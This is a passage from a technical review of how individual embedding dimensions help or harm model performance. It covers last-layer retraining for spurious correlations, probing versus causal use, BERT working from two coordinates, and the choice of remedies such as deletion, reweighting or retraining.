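Later work mostly confirmed that the features are good. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training learns features about as useful as those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations. They also found that the architecture and pretraining make a large difference.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied the source of this improvement in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, in both the original training data and the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. When the two were equally balanced, it did about as well as training the whole network. The remedy therefore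 depends on the balance of the retraining data, and retraining on more data with the same bias would achieve little.

A new last layer cannot correct some encoder faults. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly during training, a new classifier could not recover the vehicle well from the network's features. They also tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training can leave the network with worse features than it had after pretraining if the relevant features predict the label less reliably than the spurious ones.

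Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found a problem closer to that of embedding dimensions in networks that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. The retrained last layer gave zero weight to 96% of the network's outputs, many of which responded to patches or skin. But some of the outputs it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Deleting such an output removes information about the lesion as well as the patch. Changing its weight can't separate the two either, unless other outputs track the patch and can cancel its effect.

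Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Class balance, rather than patches, may explain part of both changes. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in the original training set, but the two were equally common in the second, so the new classifier should call more lesions of any kind malignant.

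For text encoders, much of the evidence suggests that the harm comes from the readout. Parupudi raised the scores of E5-Mistral and similar models by changing only the similarity measure, and the adapter and selector in *Learning to Select* improved retrieval with the encoder frozen. Rudman and colleagues found a few cases in which a threshold on one coordinate beat the full classification layer, although that layer could have used the same coordinate and ignored the rest. Some of those cases may be luck, since each model has hundreds of coordinates to choose from. Nobody has measured how much of the harm in an encoder such as MPNet would remain after fitting the best weights on plenty of new queries.

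### Presence, use and meaning

A leave-one-out effect doesn't show what a coordinate represents. If deleting coordinate 417 lowers nDCG@10 by 0.001, the coordinate might track a text's topic, its length, or a mixture of many properties.

In probing, one chooses a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict it from the embedding. An accurate probe shows that the embedding contains the information, but not that anything uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses such properties by removing them from its internal vectors and measuring how much its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the predictions.

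Within one network, a probe can do poorly on vectors that affect the output and well on vectors that don't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count easily, but those vectors no longer influenced the answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses, in models of nested brackets, where the correct mechanism is known exactly.

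A probe's weights alone are not enough to identify which features a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features chosen partly by their activations changed the model's behavior 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction.

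To understand a harmful dimension, researchers therefore need to identify a property it carries, then remove that property and check the score. Researchers did both when they erased language information from multilingual embeddings, as did Wu and colleagues with a filter built from a language model's output matrix. After filtering, more of the tokens that best matched an embedding were related to the text, and task scores rose. For the coordinates that lower performance in MPNet or Contriever, researchers have so far reported only the scores.

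### When two coordinates do the work of 768

Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, found that a fine-tuned BERT can do without nearly all of its final vector. They fine-tuned the model separately on eight language tasks using all 768 dimensions, then gave the trained classifier only two of them at test time. For each task, they tried between 2,945 and 14,726 of the 294,528 possible pairs. They ranked the pairs on validation data and scored the best ones on separate test data, so that choosing the best pairs would not inflate their scores.

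The last column of the table comes from another experiment, in which BERT's pretrained layers were frozen and two new layers were trained on top, using the whole vector. Scores are accuracies in percent, except on STS-B and CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | All 768 | Best pair | All 768, BERT frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 94.8 | 94.2 | 78.4 |
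| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 88.7 | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | 86.1 | 19.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 77.9 | 76.5 | 69.6 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 67.5 | 65.3 | 59.6 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 53.1 | 54.3 | 0.0 |
| MNLI (implied, contradicted or neither) | 83.2 | 75.1 | 54.5 |

The frozen scores suggest an explanation. Fine-tuning largely rebuilds the final vector around the task. For a choice between two classes, it only has to move the vector one way along some direction u for one class and the opposite way for the other:

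x = c·u + noise, with c = 1 or −1

Coordinate i is then c·uᵢ plus noise, so any coordinate where uᵢ is large compared with the noise can be used to identify the class. Two coordinates can be enough because hundreds carry the same signal. MNLI may have been the exception because it has three classes, which generally need two such directions. Its best set of three coordinates reached 78.8%.

The result provides little evidence about harm. The full vector scored higher than the best pair on every task except CoLA, where the 1.2-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, whose scores ranged from 50.3 to 54.5. The result also doesn't apply to a general-purpose encoder, which has to rank documents on subjects that nobody specified in advance.

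A coordinate that is vital in one set can be nearly useless in another, so there is no simple list of important coordinates. Fukuhata and Kano took their best sets of three, removed one coordinate at a time, and collected the five whose removal lowered performance most. For sentence similarity, pairs drawn from these five had test scores between −6.4 and 58.8, far below the 86.1 of the best sampled pair.

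They suggest that this redundancy lets BERT handle several tasks at once, because a model fine-tuned on one task and then another did as well on the second as a model trained on it directly. But they didn't retest the first task, so the model may have overwritten what it had learned from it.

### What an average can hide

On CoLA, the best pairs of coordinates matched the full vector's score but made different mistakes. Fukuhata and Kano examined sentences that the full vector classified correctly and all five of the best pairs got wrong. These included grammatical sentences with unusual word order, such as one beginning "this problem, the sooner you solve". The other 766 coordinates may help with rare constructions that hardly affect the average. However, Fukuhata and Kano didn't describe the sentences that the pairs got right and the full vector got wrong, so the comparison is one-sided.

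Zhu and colleagues measured the same kind of unevenness across groups of tasks. Shortening their 2,048-dimensional embeddings to the first 128 coordinates lowered the average score from 58.0 to 49.8.

| Tasks | All 2,048 | Loss at 128, plain truncation | Loss at 128, trained compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 48.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Agent tasks (finding tools or screens) | 45.3 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
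| Visual documents | 77.7 | 13.9 | 7.0 |

Even the trained compression lost much more on documents than on audio, so someone who tested only audio would wrongly conclude that the missing 1,920 coordinates hardly matter. Zhu and colleagues think that audio queries mostly need broad categories, while finding the right page among similar-looking ones depends on small differences, which the embeddings express along low-variance directions. That would explain the larger loss on documents, but they didn't test it by removing those directions alone.

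No benchmark covers everything a user might ask for. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) notes that QUEST, which has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query, allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ different sets of results, but its queries cover only 3,357 of them. The paper therefore introduces LIMIT, a dataset of short texts about what people like. Its 1,000 queries are questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each has two correct answers, and together they cover almost every possible pair drawn from 46 of the 50,000 documents.

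The leading encoders of 2025 struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their first hundred results, and their scores rose with the number of dimensions. So coordinates that seem dispensable on BEIR can matter for queries that combine documents in ways BEIR doesn't test. The number of dimensions isn't the only limit, because free vectors optimised directly for the 46 documents succeeded with 12 dimensions, while real encoders with far more still failed.

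The CLIP directions that Grzywaczewski and colleagues linked to placeholder images are noise for recognising animals, but they could have an ordinary, untested use in cleaning up an image collection.

### Choosing a remedy

Deletion, new weights and a new training objective rest on different assumptions about where the harm comes from.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
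| Delete dimensions | They do more harm than good on every task the embeddings will serve | A reliable list of harmful dimensions |
| Learn new weights | The useful information is present, and the readout can separate it | Labelled examples that resemble future use |
| Train with a new objective | The encoder causes the harm, and correcting it won't cost more elsewhere | Retraining, and new embeddings for every stored document |

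Deleting a harmful dimension takes the least computation and shortens the vectors, but it discards whatever else the dimension carries, so it assumes that nothing useful is lost. This assumption is plausible for E5-Mistral's outliers as a group, at least for English retrieval. It is much less plausible for MPNet's 595 degrading dimensions, because whether a dimension is labeled degrading depends heavily on the benchmark.

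New weights can keep a weak signal instead of losing it, as the best weights did for the tenth dimension in the retrieval example, but poorly chosen weights can lower performance. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested nine training-free corrections on five encoders. Removing a single direction that the embeddings share helped, while full whitening lowered the scores of all five encoders by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Whitening gives the weakest directions as much weight as the strongest, and for these encoders they evidently weren't as useful.

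The same study compared removing the direction of the average embedding with removing the first principal component. The two methods gave scores within 0.18 points of each other, even though the directions were sometimes almost perpendicular. A higher score after a removal therefore does not reliably show which direction was lowering performance.

Learned weights avoid such blanket assumptions, but they need enough examples, with a mix of queries similar to what users will send. They also offer an easy way to choose between the remedies. One could fit one weight per coordinate separately on each of several collections, then score the results on new queries from each. If a coordinate's weight were near zero on every collection, that would justify deleting it. If its weight differed between collections, that would suggest a conflict between tasks, which is better handled in the readout. If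 performance stayed poor after reweighting while another encoder of the same size did well, the case for retraining would be much stronger.

Unlike the other two approaches, a new training objective could separate properties that the encoder has mixed together. But it could also move the harm to something the benchmark doesn't measure. A proper test would compare pairs of encoders trained on the same data from the same starting weights, one with the new objective and one without, on tasks that weren't used to design the objective. A smaller number of degrading dimensions would not be enough to show that the objective works, since a rotation alone can change that number.
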